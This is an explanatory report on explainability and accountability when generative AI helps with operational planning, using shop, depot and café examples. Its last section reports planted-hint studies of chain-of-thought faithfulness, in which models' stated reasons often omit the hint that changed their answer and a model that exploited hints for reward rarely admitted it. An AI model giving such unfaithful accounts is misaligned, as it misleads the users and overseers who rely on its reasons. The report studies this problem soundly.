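# Explainability and accountability of generative AI in operational planning

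## Generative planning systems and the meaning of explainability and accountability

Operational planning means deciding which resources do what, where and when, over periods of hours to months, such as how much stock goes to each shop, which driver takes which route, or how many officers are posted outside a stadium. Much of it draws on operations research, an applied branch of mathematics that uses models and optimisation to solve complex problems. Managers now also use generative AI, software that produces new text, images or code on request. *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (2026) surveys nearly 180 publications, up to May 2026, on combining language models with operations research. A generative planning system is explainable to the extent that its users can get a usable account of why it produced a given output. Accountability concerns who has to answer for what the organisation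 then does.

Someone who asks for an explanation of a generated plan may want to know why the plan is good, why the model produced it, or who approved it and with which data. For example, a planner at a chain of shops approves her system's proposal to send 40 patio heaters to store 14, and her director asks why. She might reply that store 14 earns the most on each heater. She might reply that the language model repeated the figure from last week's plan, which was included in its prompt. Or she might reply that she approved the plan on Tuesday morning, using Monday's sales forecast. All three replies can be true at once, and an organisation can have an excellent answer to one of these questions and no answer to the others.

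The reply about earnings is the easiest to make exact. Suppose the warehouse holds 100 heaters. Store 14 can sell up to 40 of them at a profit of £12 each, store 9 up to 50 at £10, and store 22 up to 30 at £8. An objective is the quantity a plan should maximise or minimise, here the total profit 12a + 10b + 8c, where a, b and c are the units sent to stores 14, 9 and 22. A constraint is a limit that every acceptable plan must respect. Here, a + b + c cannot exceed 100, and no store can receive more than it can sell. A solver is software that finds the best plan for a given objective and constraints. The best plan here sends 40, 50 and 10 units to the three stores and earns £1,060. Moving ten heaters from store 14 to store 22 would reduce profit by £40. That comparison is an explanation of the plan, meaning an account of why it is better than an alternative, given the objective, constraints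 and data.

An explanation that holds "given the data" can be sound even when the plan turns out to be poor. If store 14 sells only 25 heaters, the plan earns £880, whereas sending the other 15 to store 22 would have brought in £1,000.

### Where the recommendation comes from

The answers the planner can give depend on how her organisation has connected the language model to the rest of its planning. A language model produces text piece by piece by sampling from learned probabilities. There are roughly three ways to use one in planning.

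In the simplest arrangement, the planner pastes stock figures and forecasts into a chat window, and the language model writes a plan or a briefing that recommends one. The model forms the recommendation as it generates the text. No separate program contains the objective or checks the total against the 100 heaters in the warehouse. Wang and Li (2025), in *Large Language Models in Operations Research*, call this direct solving.

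A language model can also sit between the manager and a solver or forecasting tool. Suppose the planner asks what happens if store 22 must have at least 20 units. The language model turns the question into an extra constraint, c ≥ 20, the solver computes a new plan, and the language model reports that profit falls by £20 and that the ten extra units come from store 9, not store 14. OptiGuide, a prototype for supply-chain planners, works this way. The solver computes the recommendation, but the language model can still misreport the result or mistranslate the question, in which case the solver gives a correct answer to the wrong question. The risk grows when the language model drafts the whole mathematical model from a verbal description, which Wang and Li call automatic modelling, because a constraint missing from the draft is then missing from every plan. They also describe systems in which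 a language model generates heuristics, rules of thumb that a conventional search procedure then uses to compute the plan.

An agent is a language model that can call tools and carry out actions such as placing an order. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the tools and connecting code "scaffolding", which lets the system keep notes, browse, operate a computer and pursue a goal with much less human oversight. An agent that manages heater stock might look up the forecast, run a solver, find that the warehouse has too few heaters and order more. It is hard to trace the recommendation to one source, because the forecasting tool supplies one number, the solver supplies another, and the language model's output determines which tool runs, on what inputs, and whether the result becomes an order. The agent may also place the order without first showing anyone a proposal they could refuse.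 *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the OpenRouter platform, describes a shift from single answers towards multi-step work with tools. Its data cover many kinds of use, with programming prominent among them, so they don't measure how many planning departments run agents.

### How a language model produces text

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's weights, the strengths of the connections in its network, so that the model predicts its training text better. Developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. In use, the model takes the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step, so each generated word becomes an input when the model generates the next (Schneider, 2024, *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*). After "store 14 should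 receive", the token "40" might have a probability of 0.6 and "35" a probability of 0.2. A capable model may well have learned to do the arithmetic behind the right figure, but the procedure would be the same if it had not.

Many current models also write out their working before they answer, which developers call a chain of thought. The model generates this text token by token, as it does the answer. The working becomes part of the input, so it can change the answer, and often improves it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle, adapted from real outputs, about a thing that is dark in the morning light, gets ground and then drowned. A system without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube", while a system with one considered a pencil and a candle before correctly answering "coffee bean". The first system also gave numbered reasons, including the claim that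 a white cube looks dark once it is in coffee, but it wrote them after its answer. Written reasoning is generated text in both cases, and researchers have to test whether it matches the computation that produced the answer.

Sampling also explains why the same question can get different answers, since the software may draw "40" one time and "35" the next. Developers can turn this randomness off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. The answers still vary, which Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. For example, a computer may calculate (10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ as 0, but (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is and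 affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The resulting tiny differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the software picks.

Thinking Machines sent one large model the same request, to tell the user about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers kept the order of the additions the same in every run, all 1,000 responses matched. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the better version of this fix raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. Whoever runs the server can therefore get repeatable answers by accepting the delay, but a planner who rents a model over the internet usually does not have that option.

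Both birthplaces are correct, and the test doesn't show how often a stock figure would move from 40 to 35. The effects may be larger when a model reasons at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy. This variation matters to the planner because, if she puts her director's question to the language model on Thursday, it will generate new text from whatever the conversation then contains rather than replay what happened on Tuesday.

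### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of the model is an account of what in the language model or its input produced its output. A faithful explanation correctly identifies what produced the output, while a merely plausible one only sounds right. This form of the distinction owes much to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which criticizes researchers for often conflating the two.

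Suppose the language model copied the 40 from last week's plan and then wrote that store 14 earns the most per heater. That sentence correctly explains why the plan makes sense, and anyone can check it against the three profit figures, but it is unfaithful to the model because it doesn't describe how the model got the number. The discrepancy costs nothing this week, but it will start to cost money when store 14's profit per heater drops and the model still copies the 40, giving a new and equally fluent reason for it.

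Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge, even by reading carefully, whether an explanation is faithful to how a model reached its answer, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for its answer, but picks random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would perform better, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the answer arose. A planning tool that attached tidy reasons to good plans and clumsy ones to bad plans would help planners in the same way. Where someone relies on the explanation as a true report, as a judge might with a prediction of reoffending,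 a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

Because every explanation simplifies, every method will fail on some inputs, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a given task or range of inputs. A method might, for example, be good enough for routine restocking but useless in the week before Christmas. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly and researchers must rely on indirect tests whose results can vary across tasks and models. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human feedback could make models' explanations of themselves less faithful. The paper offers this as a conjecture, but it seems likely enough if raters reward explanations that convince them.

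Some authors also call an output faithful when it sticks to the user's input, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that researchers confuse this with faithfulness about reasoning. For example, a briefing can reproduce every number in Monday's forecast correctly and still misstate where the 40 came from.

### Accountability, traceability and liability

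It is still unclear who answers to the director. The most useful account of that relation comes from public administration, where Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had European officials in mind, but his forum can be a superior, so the definition also fits a retail chain fairly well.

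The planner is the actor and the director is the forum. She has to tell him what she did and why. He can ask whether Monday's forecast was the latest one and whether she compared the plan with any other. He then judges what she did, and may be satisfied, change the allocation, or take the episode into account at her annual review. Bovens insists that consequences be possible, even if none follow, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. The planner would be doing just that if the director could neither change the plan nor affect her position. The director is also an actor when the board asks him about heater sales, since middle managers occupy both roles.

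The planner must justify her own conduct, which is easy to forget when discussing software. If she says "the system recommended it", she is describing her decision to accept a recommendation, and the director can ask whether that decision was reasonable. In Bovens's account, the actors are people and organisations. The planner can draw on a justification generated by a language model, but she still has to answer to the director herself.

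Often, though, she is only one of several people who contributed to the figure. An analyst wrote the standing instructions to the language model, a data team built the forecast, and a supplier replaced the model with a newer version in the spring. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes organisational conduct as "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, every member equally, or each individual according to their contribution. Bovens considers individual accountability the most morally adequate, but it requires the forum to find out who contributed what.

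That requires traceability, the ability to reconstruct from records which data, model, settings and people led to a decision. Traceability supports accountability but is not the same thing. Bovens makes the same point about transparency, which gives a forum information but need not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. A company can log every request and approval without anyone reading the log, and a director can hold a planner to account without a log, though they will have to rely on memory. Researchers have also paid rather little attention to traceability. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Responsible?*, found that safety benchmarks for generative AI cover bias and toxicity extensively, but offer little coverage of provenance (where data and outputs came from) or the failures of whole agent systems.

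Legal liability is a duty in law to compensate someone or bear a penalty. Bovens treats courts as one of several kinds of forum, distinguished by their detailed legal standards. The planner can be held accountable without being legally liable, for example by losing her bonus over store 14 when no one has broken a law. A court can also hold the company liable for a broken supply contract without establishing which employee was at fault, since most Western countries accept corporate liability.

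Control sets limits before an agent acts, whereas accountability mostly applies afterwards. For example, a rule might bar an agent from ordering more than £5,000 of stock. Such rules are part of an organisation's decision rights, which define who, or which system, may commit it to an action. Proposals such as the assured autonomy framework address these rules.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the planner's reply. Philosophical argument can address whether she can answer for a plan nobody can explain. Tests on language models can show whether the stated reasons match what produced the 40, and prototypes show whether a solver's plan stays accurate when translated into plain words. Controlled experiments examine what planners do with recommendations and reasons, while field studies and surveys examine what happens in working organisations. The police report on the match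 between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv is a single documented failure, so it can show how things went wrong once but not how often they do. Proposed designs for records and decision rights can show what an organisation could build, but trials are needed to show whether it would work.

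## Philosophical arguments: must a plan be explained before someone can answer for it?

On Thursday, the manager of a frozen-food depot asks a language model for Saturday night's roster. She pastes in last Saturday's roster, the staff list and the rule that every night shift needs two licensed forklift drivers. The model returns a roster with Tom and Priya as the drivers and a note that they provide full forklift cover. She approves it. The staff list showed that Tom's licence had run out on Wednesday. On Saturday night, Priya unloads alone, two lorries wait until morning, and the depot throws away £9,000 of fish. On Monday, the operations director asks the manager why she approved the roster.

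Nobody knows why the model picked Tom. It may have copied him from last Saturday, but the roster would look the same either way. One line of argument concludes that the manager therefore can't be accountable for it:

1. A person is accountable for acting on a recommendation only if she can justify acting on it to someone entitled to ask.
2. She can justify acting on it only if she can explain why the system recommended it.
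3. Nobody can explain why a generative model recommended what it did.
4. So nobody is accountable for acting on a generative model's recommendation.

This argument is a reconstruction, but its parts are common. *Experiential AI* (Hemment, Aylett and colleagues, 2019) holds that a system "cannot be held to account" unless people can see how it operates and get explanations they understand. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) starts from Bovens's model of an actor answering to a forum. It divides accountability into information, explanation and possible consequences, so a gap in the information weakens the other two. *Accountability of Generative AI* (Nakao, 2025) comes closest to the conclusion, arguing that if even experts can't say why a model gave a particular result, nobody can account for that result in the sense of explaining it.

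"Accountable" can mean having to answer for a decision or being able to answer for it well. The manager has to give the director an account whether or not she has a good one, just as an employee who loses his receipts still has to account for his expenses. If she can only say "I don't know why it chose Tom", she has given a poor account and may face consequences for it. Her ignorance might make it unfair to blame her, or leave the director unable to prevent a repeat, but she would still have to answer.

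The argument also conflates justifying a decision with explaining a system. The director can get a full answer about Tom without learning anything about the model: the rule required two licensed drivers, the staff list showed when his licence expired, and the manager didn't compare them. If the licence had been valid, the same comparison would have helped justify her approval. Busuioc also distinguishes how an algorithm reached its output from the role that output played in a human decision, though she thinks oversight has to examine both.

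Checking a plan against a list won't always work. Suppose both licences were valid, but the model assigned nine people to a night shift that needed twelve. No rule fixes the right number, because it depends on how many lorries arrive and how fast a tired crew works. The manager then needs another reason to trust the model's number.

### Testing the system instead of explaining it

The philosopher Alex John London argues that a good test record can justify relying on a system that no one can explain. He draws on medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and where some well-explained treatments did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of the disease implied that removing more tissue would stop the cancer returning, but a series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London thinks that where knowledge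 of causes is patchy, careful testing is a better reason to trust a system than an explanation is, and that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate systems puts patients at risk. He wants regulators to limit a system to the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, and hospitals to compare it with existing practice and keep auditing it.

On this view, the manager could tell the director that, over a hundred past Saturdays, the tool's rosters would have left the depot short-staffed six times, while her own had done so eleven times. That counts as a justification, and the director can probe it by asking who ran the test and whether it included bank holidays.

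A score only reflects what somebody measured, though. A tool might keep every shift covered by giving the same four people all the Saturday nights, and a coverage score wouldn't show that choice. Busuioc argues that designers make value choices when they balance competing goals, and that outsiders can't dispute those choices until someone makes them explicit.

London's argument also fits some parts of planning better than others. He confines it to fields where people understand causes poorly, and contrasts them with structural engineering, where an engineer can show why a bridge will hold. Forecasting Saturday's workload is somewhat like medicine, but checking a licence is more like engineering, and a low average error rate is a weak excuse for skipping a check that takes a minute. Aspirin also stays the same from year to year, whereas a supplier can replace a language model overnight, so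 a test from the spring may be of little use by the autumn. Nakao points out that when a rented model's answers change, its users can't easily tell whether their own prompts or the supplier's update caused the change.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not an equally compelling one against every medical system that lacks explainability. This conclusion seems about right for the depot too, as long as the person approving the roster can refuse it.

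### Using a model that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would avoid the problem by not using opaque models for high-stakes decisions at all. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. Developers often "explain" one by building a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, it misrepresents the original in the other 10 per cent of cases. Even an imitation that nearly always agrees may use different information.

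Rudin's alternative is an interpretable model, constrained in form so that people can follow it. She denies that this usually reduces accuracy when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised variables. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well. Complexity also makes mistakes more likely. Rudin notes that if staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error (for 130 independent entries the figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent).

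Rudin therefore considers a mandate that would bar anyone from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) presents this as a burden of proof on the deployer and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify. Rudin also offers a weaker version, in which organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are.

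Her examples are predictions about people, but the idea applies rather well to rosters. A solver with written constraints is an obvious candidate for the interpretable alternative. Few managers could follow every step of its search, but anyone can read the constraint "two drivers whose licences are valid on the date of the shift" and check the roster against it. With that constraint and the correct dates, a solver would not have counted Tom as a driver. The depot would then have to explain why it let a language model write the roster directly.

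*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that many real problems are beyond intrinsically explainable models, and much of a manager's work seems to be among them. A solver can take the licence rule, but it can't use forty emails about who could swap with whom until someone turns them into constraints. *No silver bullet* adds that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition. Rudin accepts that its meaning varies by field, which is reasonable for a researcher but makes a mandate awkward for a regulator to enforce. Her proposal is also limited to decisions that deeply affect lives, which would plausibly include an ambulance crew's roster and exclude most shipments of fish.

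### Treating the system like a force of nature

Nakao asks what should follow if generative AI can't be made transparent. Society could prohibit it, because public or high-risk decisions shouldn't involve a technology whose results nobody can answer for. Or people could keep using it as they use natural phenomena they only partly understand, relying on some assurance about how inputs relate to outputs. Nakao calls such a technology "artificially created nature" and proposes handling it under the precautionary principle, which means acting against a possible harm before science has established the cause.

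Nakao illustrates precaution with two examples. A chemical plant may run until people nearby show signs of harm, but should then stop even if nobody has proved the connection. A new medicine should stay off the market until trials have shown that it is safe. Nakao observes that society has not agreed on what level of safety to require of generative AI, and suggests that citizens should help to decide through consensus conferences, citizens' juries and online platforms.

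The proposal's illustrations suggest some duties for a company that deploys the technology, though the proposal doesn't state them. If the depot followed the chemical-plant rule, it would suspend generated rosters after losing the fish. Under the medicine rule, it would have produced them alongside the manual ones for some months before using any. The director could check whether the manager had done either, without anyone looking inside the model.

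The precautions make sense without the metaphor, which is less helpful. Unlike the tides, a language model is trained by a company that sells access to it, can alter it and may keep its details secret. Calling the product a kind of nature risks making those commercial choices look like natural events outside anyone's control.

### Explanations for the user's understanding

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) proposes "explanatory AI" as a complement to conventional explainable AI. Conventional methods try to show how a model arrived at an output, often with numerical scores for each input, while explanatory AI aims to show why a recommendation makes sense in the user's own field. A generative system would do this in conversation, at a level suited to the listener. The evidence comes from six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts.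 The nurses wanted advice linked to the patient and the task, and never expressed a wish to understand the algorithm. Meske and colleagues illustrate their ten design principles with mock-ups but have not tested any with users, and they claim no evidence that the approach improves decisions.

Meske and colleagues separate an explanation's plausibility from four other qualities: fidelity to the basis it claims to represent, factual truth, agreement with professional knowledge, and usefulness for the decision. This distinction rules out telling users whatever satisfies them. An explanation may leave out detail, but it must never assert a reason that its basis doesn't support. If nobody can verify an explanation, the system should by default withhold it or mark it as unverified.

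Their definition of fidelity is hard to apply to the depot. It requires an explanation to match the decision logic of the separate system that made the recommendation or, when the generative system works alone, to match that system's sources. At the depot, one language model wrote both the roster and the reason. If the model counts as the decision system, somebody has to find out why it chose Tom, which nobody can do by reading its text. If it counts as working alone, the reason only has to agree with the staff list. The sentence about full forklift cover did not agree with the list, but a sentence that did might still not describe how the model chose Tom.

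Whether an unfaithful explanation can serve accountability depends on what the director wants to know. If Tom's licence had been valid, the sentence about forklift cover would have been true, and the manager could have given it as her reason, provided she had checked it and had approved the roster for that reason. It would hardly matter to that justification that the model had only copied the name. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* makes a related claim for clinicians, that even approximate explanations of a black box can help them justify decisions. After a failure, however, the director wants to know what to fix. An unfaithful explanation could lead him to rewrite the forklift rule when he should remove last week's roster from the prompt.

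One nurse wanted tools to help staff "explain or justify their documentation", and the mock-up of a wound-care assistant supplies ready-to-use text for the patient's record along with its recommendation. This would save a tired nurse some time, but it could create another danger. If the manager pastes in a generated justification that she never considered, the director would learn less than from a blank space, because he would be reading reasons that played no part in her decision.

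### Who answers for the roster

Other people contributed to the failure at the depot. An analyst wrote the instruction that puts last week's roster in every prompt. The personnel department kept the licence dates in a column headed only "FLT". The supplier replaced the model in August. Head office reassigned the scheduler who used to check rosters, so the manager now approves thirty rosters in three hours every Thursday.

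Helen Nissenbaum, writing in the 1990s, argued that computing has its own problem of many hands and that three habits make it worse: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them. Rudin similarly complains that companies can profit from black boxes without necessarily being responsible for the quality of individual predictions. At the depot, the analyst can blame the column heading, personnel can blame the analyst, and everyone can blame the model. Nissenbaum's remedies include clear standards of care and strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm even if nobody proves fault. The best objection is that sorting out the contributions may not identify a culprit, because each person may have acted reasonably and the harm may have come from the combination. Strict liability would settle who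 pays for the fish, but not whether anyone acted badly.

The "responsibility gap" that Andreas Matthias described in 2004 would remain a difficulty even if only one person were involved. People normally hold someone responsible only if that person knew enough about what would happen and had enough control over it. When a machine learns from data, neither its makers nor its operators can predict everything it will do, so it may be unfair to blame any of them. Neither the supplier nor the manager could have predicted that the model would pick Tom, but the manager didn't need to predict it to be responsible. She knew, or should have known, that such tools make mistakes, and she could have refused the roster. Similarly, a dog's owner answers for letting it off the lead even if they couldn't predict the day it would bite. The gap looks wider when an AI agent posts rosters without anyone approving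 them, though someone still decided to let it do so.

Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the reverse, that people will too readily blame whoever is nearest. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She drew the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. The depot manager has six minutes for each roster, and head office can point to her approval whenever one fails. But Elish gives no measure of how little control makes blame unfair, so a careless manager could also describe herself as a crumple zone. Six minutes may be too short to check forty people against every rule, but it is probably long enough to check two licences.

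Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's 2018 account of meaningful human control, written with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind, sets two conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Tracing, which an organisation can try to meet in advance, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The manager knows that she answers for the roster, but nobody has told her that the model may copy names from an example. The supplier's engineers may know that, but don't think of themselves as answering for the depot's fish. If no one else has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, the tracing condition is not met. The depot could meet it by training the manager or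 by giving the job of approval to someone who understands the tool.

Tracing requires a general understanding of the system and its weaknesses, which is much less than an explanation of every output, so it is practical for a depot with thirty rosters a week. But it is also easy to fake. Head office could send the manager on a half-day course, have her sign a form, and leave her with the same six minutes. She would then meet the condition on paper and be easier to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that such a course doesn't give her real understanding, but someone still has to decide how much understanding is enough.

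### Which of these disputes facts could settle

Having to answer for a decision is different from answering well, and a reason for approving a roster is different from the cause of the model's output. These distinctions are conceptual, so no experiment on language models could overturn them, and they are enough to block the argument that an unexplained recommendation leaves nobody accountable. How much the depot may risk disrupting other people's weekends, and who should bear the consequences when a roster goes wrong, are questions of value. Evidence can inform them, but people with the same evidence may still disagree.

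Most of the practical disagreements depend on facts. London's reply works for rostering only if someone has tested the tool on rostering and the results still hold after the supplier's next update. Rudin's mandate would bind the depot only if a solver can produce rosters as good as the language model's. The claim that nobody can explain a generative model's output may need revising as researchers' methods improve. Whether the manager had meaningful control depends partly on how people behave when they have thirty rosters to approve, each with a fluent reason attached. If such reasons lead managers to check fewer licences, an explanation meant to help her answer for the roster would make the failure more likely.

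## Tests on language models: do the stated reasons show how an answer was produced?

A purchasing manager for a chain of cafés asks a language model which of four suppliers should provide next month's paper cups. Her request includes prices, delivery records and a remark that the director prefers supplier B. The model recommends B, citing B's reliable deliveries. If it actually chose B because of the remark, the stated reason is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible.

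Many researchers treat a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, as an account of how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to make models interpretable. But a manager can't tell just by reading a stated reason whether it reflects how the model produced its answer, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. To check, someone has to change the request and see what happens to the answer.

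### The planted-hint test

In a planted-hint test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a remark that could influence its answer. Among the cases where the remark changes the answer, they count how often the written reasoning mentions it. Suppose they write 100 purchasing questions in which supplier B is never the best choice, and the model avoids B every time. They then add "the director prefers supplier B" to each question, and the model switches to B in 40 of them. Its reasoning mentions the director's preference in 10 of those 40 cases, or 25 per cent.

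The rate excludes the 60 unchanged answers, because there was no switch for the reasoning to explain. It therefore doesn't show how many switches went unexplained. If a second model switched to B only four times and mentioned the director once, its rate would also be 25 per cent, but it would have three unexplained switches, compared with 30 for the first model.

A model can also switch answers by chance, since the software samples each answer. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a training method for more faithful reasoning, takes some precautions against this. Its hints point to wrong answers, and it keeps only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. The questions are also open-ended, because a model that guesses among four options will quite often pick the hinted one.

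### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues published an influential early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased questions from a collection of hard reasoning tasks, for example by attributing an answer to a supposed expert. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the design as comparing similar cases in which the bias affected the final answer but the written reasoning never mentioned it.

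In 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested two models trained to produce long chains of thought. It planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, when a hint affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length does not show a manager that the stated reasons are complete. When further training led a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

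Young then tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 498 questions about academic subjects. Each model answered every question once without a hint and six times with one, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases, one of the five kinds of hint that Young could score from text changed the answer to the hinted one, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent, nearly double Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to mention, and the scoring also differed.

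How often the reasoning acknowledged the hint varied widely with the kind of hint. The rate was 79.4 per cent for a leaked answer key and 53.9 per cent for a professor's opinion, which is the closest of the hints to a director's preference. It was lowest, at 35.5 per cent, when the hint was a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. That should worry anyone who puts last week's plan in the prompt, as the shop planner and the depot did, although a past plan is not quite the same as a claim about the model's own past answer.

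These figures describe the reasoning, which users may never see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where the model had followed it. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both texts in 32.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers. The word list included everyday words such as "source" and "consistent", so the search probably counted some texts that had nothing to do with the hint. Even so, a manager whose tool shows only the answer is likely to miss many influences that she could have found in the reasoning.

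In all these tests, the hints were in the user's own message. An agent may instead find the director's preference in an email thread that it retrieves with a tool, and may have to infer it from what people wrote. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the cue's location and the need to infer it made a difference, using 15 open-weight models and 5,100 prompts. The cues concerned matters such as a person's politics, ethics or expertise. Gema and colleagues required the reasoning to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not just mention it.

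All 15 models stated that decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when identical words came from the user, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary spelled it out. The test doesn't cover long sessions in which an agent chooses its own searches, because the researchers wrote the tool call themselves and inserted it into the conversation. The results still suggest that written reasoning may be least complete when a manager knows least about what the model has read.

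### What counts as an admission

Suppose the model notes in its reasoning that the director prefers B, compares delivery times at length and chooses B for reliability. It has mentioned the director's preference but hasn't said that this preference affected the choice. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much measured faithfulness depends on whether such reasoning is counted as faithful.

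Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A set of 38 search patterns, which looked for phrases such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4 per cent of them. When a panel of three language models reviewed the cases that the patterns had missed, the figure rose to 82.6 per cent. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had to decide whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, and it accepted 69.7 per cent. The gap between the panel method and the separate judge varied by hint:

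| Hint | Cases | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favours the answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects the answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from a leaked key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

On the professor hint, the two methods agreed in 56.5 per cent of cases, compared with about 54 per cent expected by chance. The choice of method also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the panel method, with 98.9 per cent, and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3 per cent. Young compared the scoring methods with each other and not with human readers, so the study doesn't show which is most accurate. If a company chose a planning tool because its model scored ten points higher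 on faithfulness, that gap could come from the scoring methods rather than the models.

### Does leaving something out make the reasoning unfaithful?

Reasoning that omits the director's preference may still be accurate but incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that planted-hint tests wrongly count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, because no short text can report everything that happens in a large network. They gave the usual test to three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80 per cent of affected cases. They then replaced the written reasoning in those failures with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to the original answer, even without mentioning the hint. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of the failures in many settings, and in 60 per cent in one.

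They also asked how likely at least one of several runs was to mention the hint. Suppose the model recommends B in 20 runs of the cup question and mentions the director in five of them. One run picked at random has a 25 per cent chance of mentioning him. The chance that at least one of four randomly picked runs mentions him is 1 − C(15,4)/C(20,4) = 1 − 1,365/4,845, or about 72 per cent, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. In the actual experiment, with 16 runs and a professor's hint, the chance was close to 90 per cent for one model and below 50 per cent for the other two. Extra runs made little difference when the hint was in metadata or formatting.

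Zaman and Srivastava take the rising rate as a sign that much of the reasoning was merely incomplete. This is a fair point about the models, but it doesn't help the purchasing manager much, because she acted on a single text that did not mention the director, even if another run would have.

Written reasoning can also help cause an answer while misleading its reader. The remark about the director might lead the model to write three paragraphs about B's strengths, and those paragraphs might then lead to the recommendation. The manager would read reasons that did affect the outcome, but would not learn why they emphasized B's deliveries and left out A's lower price. Zaman and Srivastava found such effects, where a hint the text didn't mention influenced the answer partly through that text.

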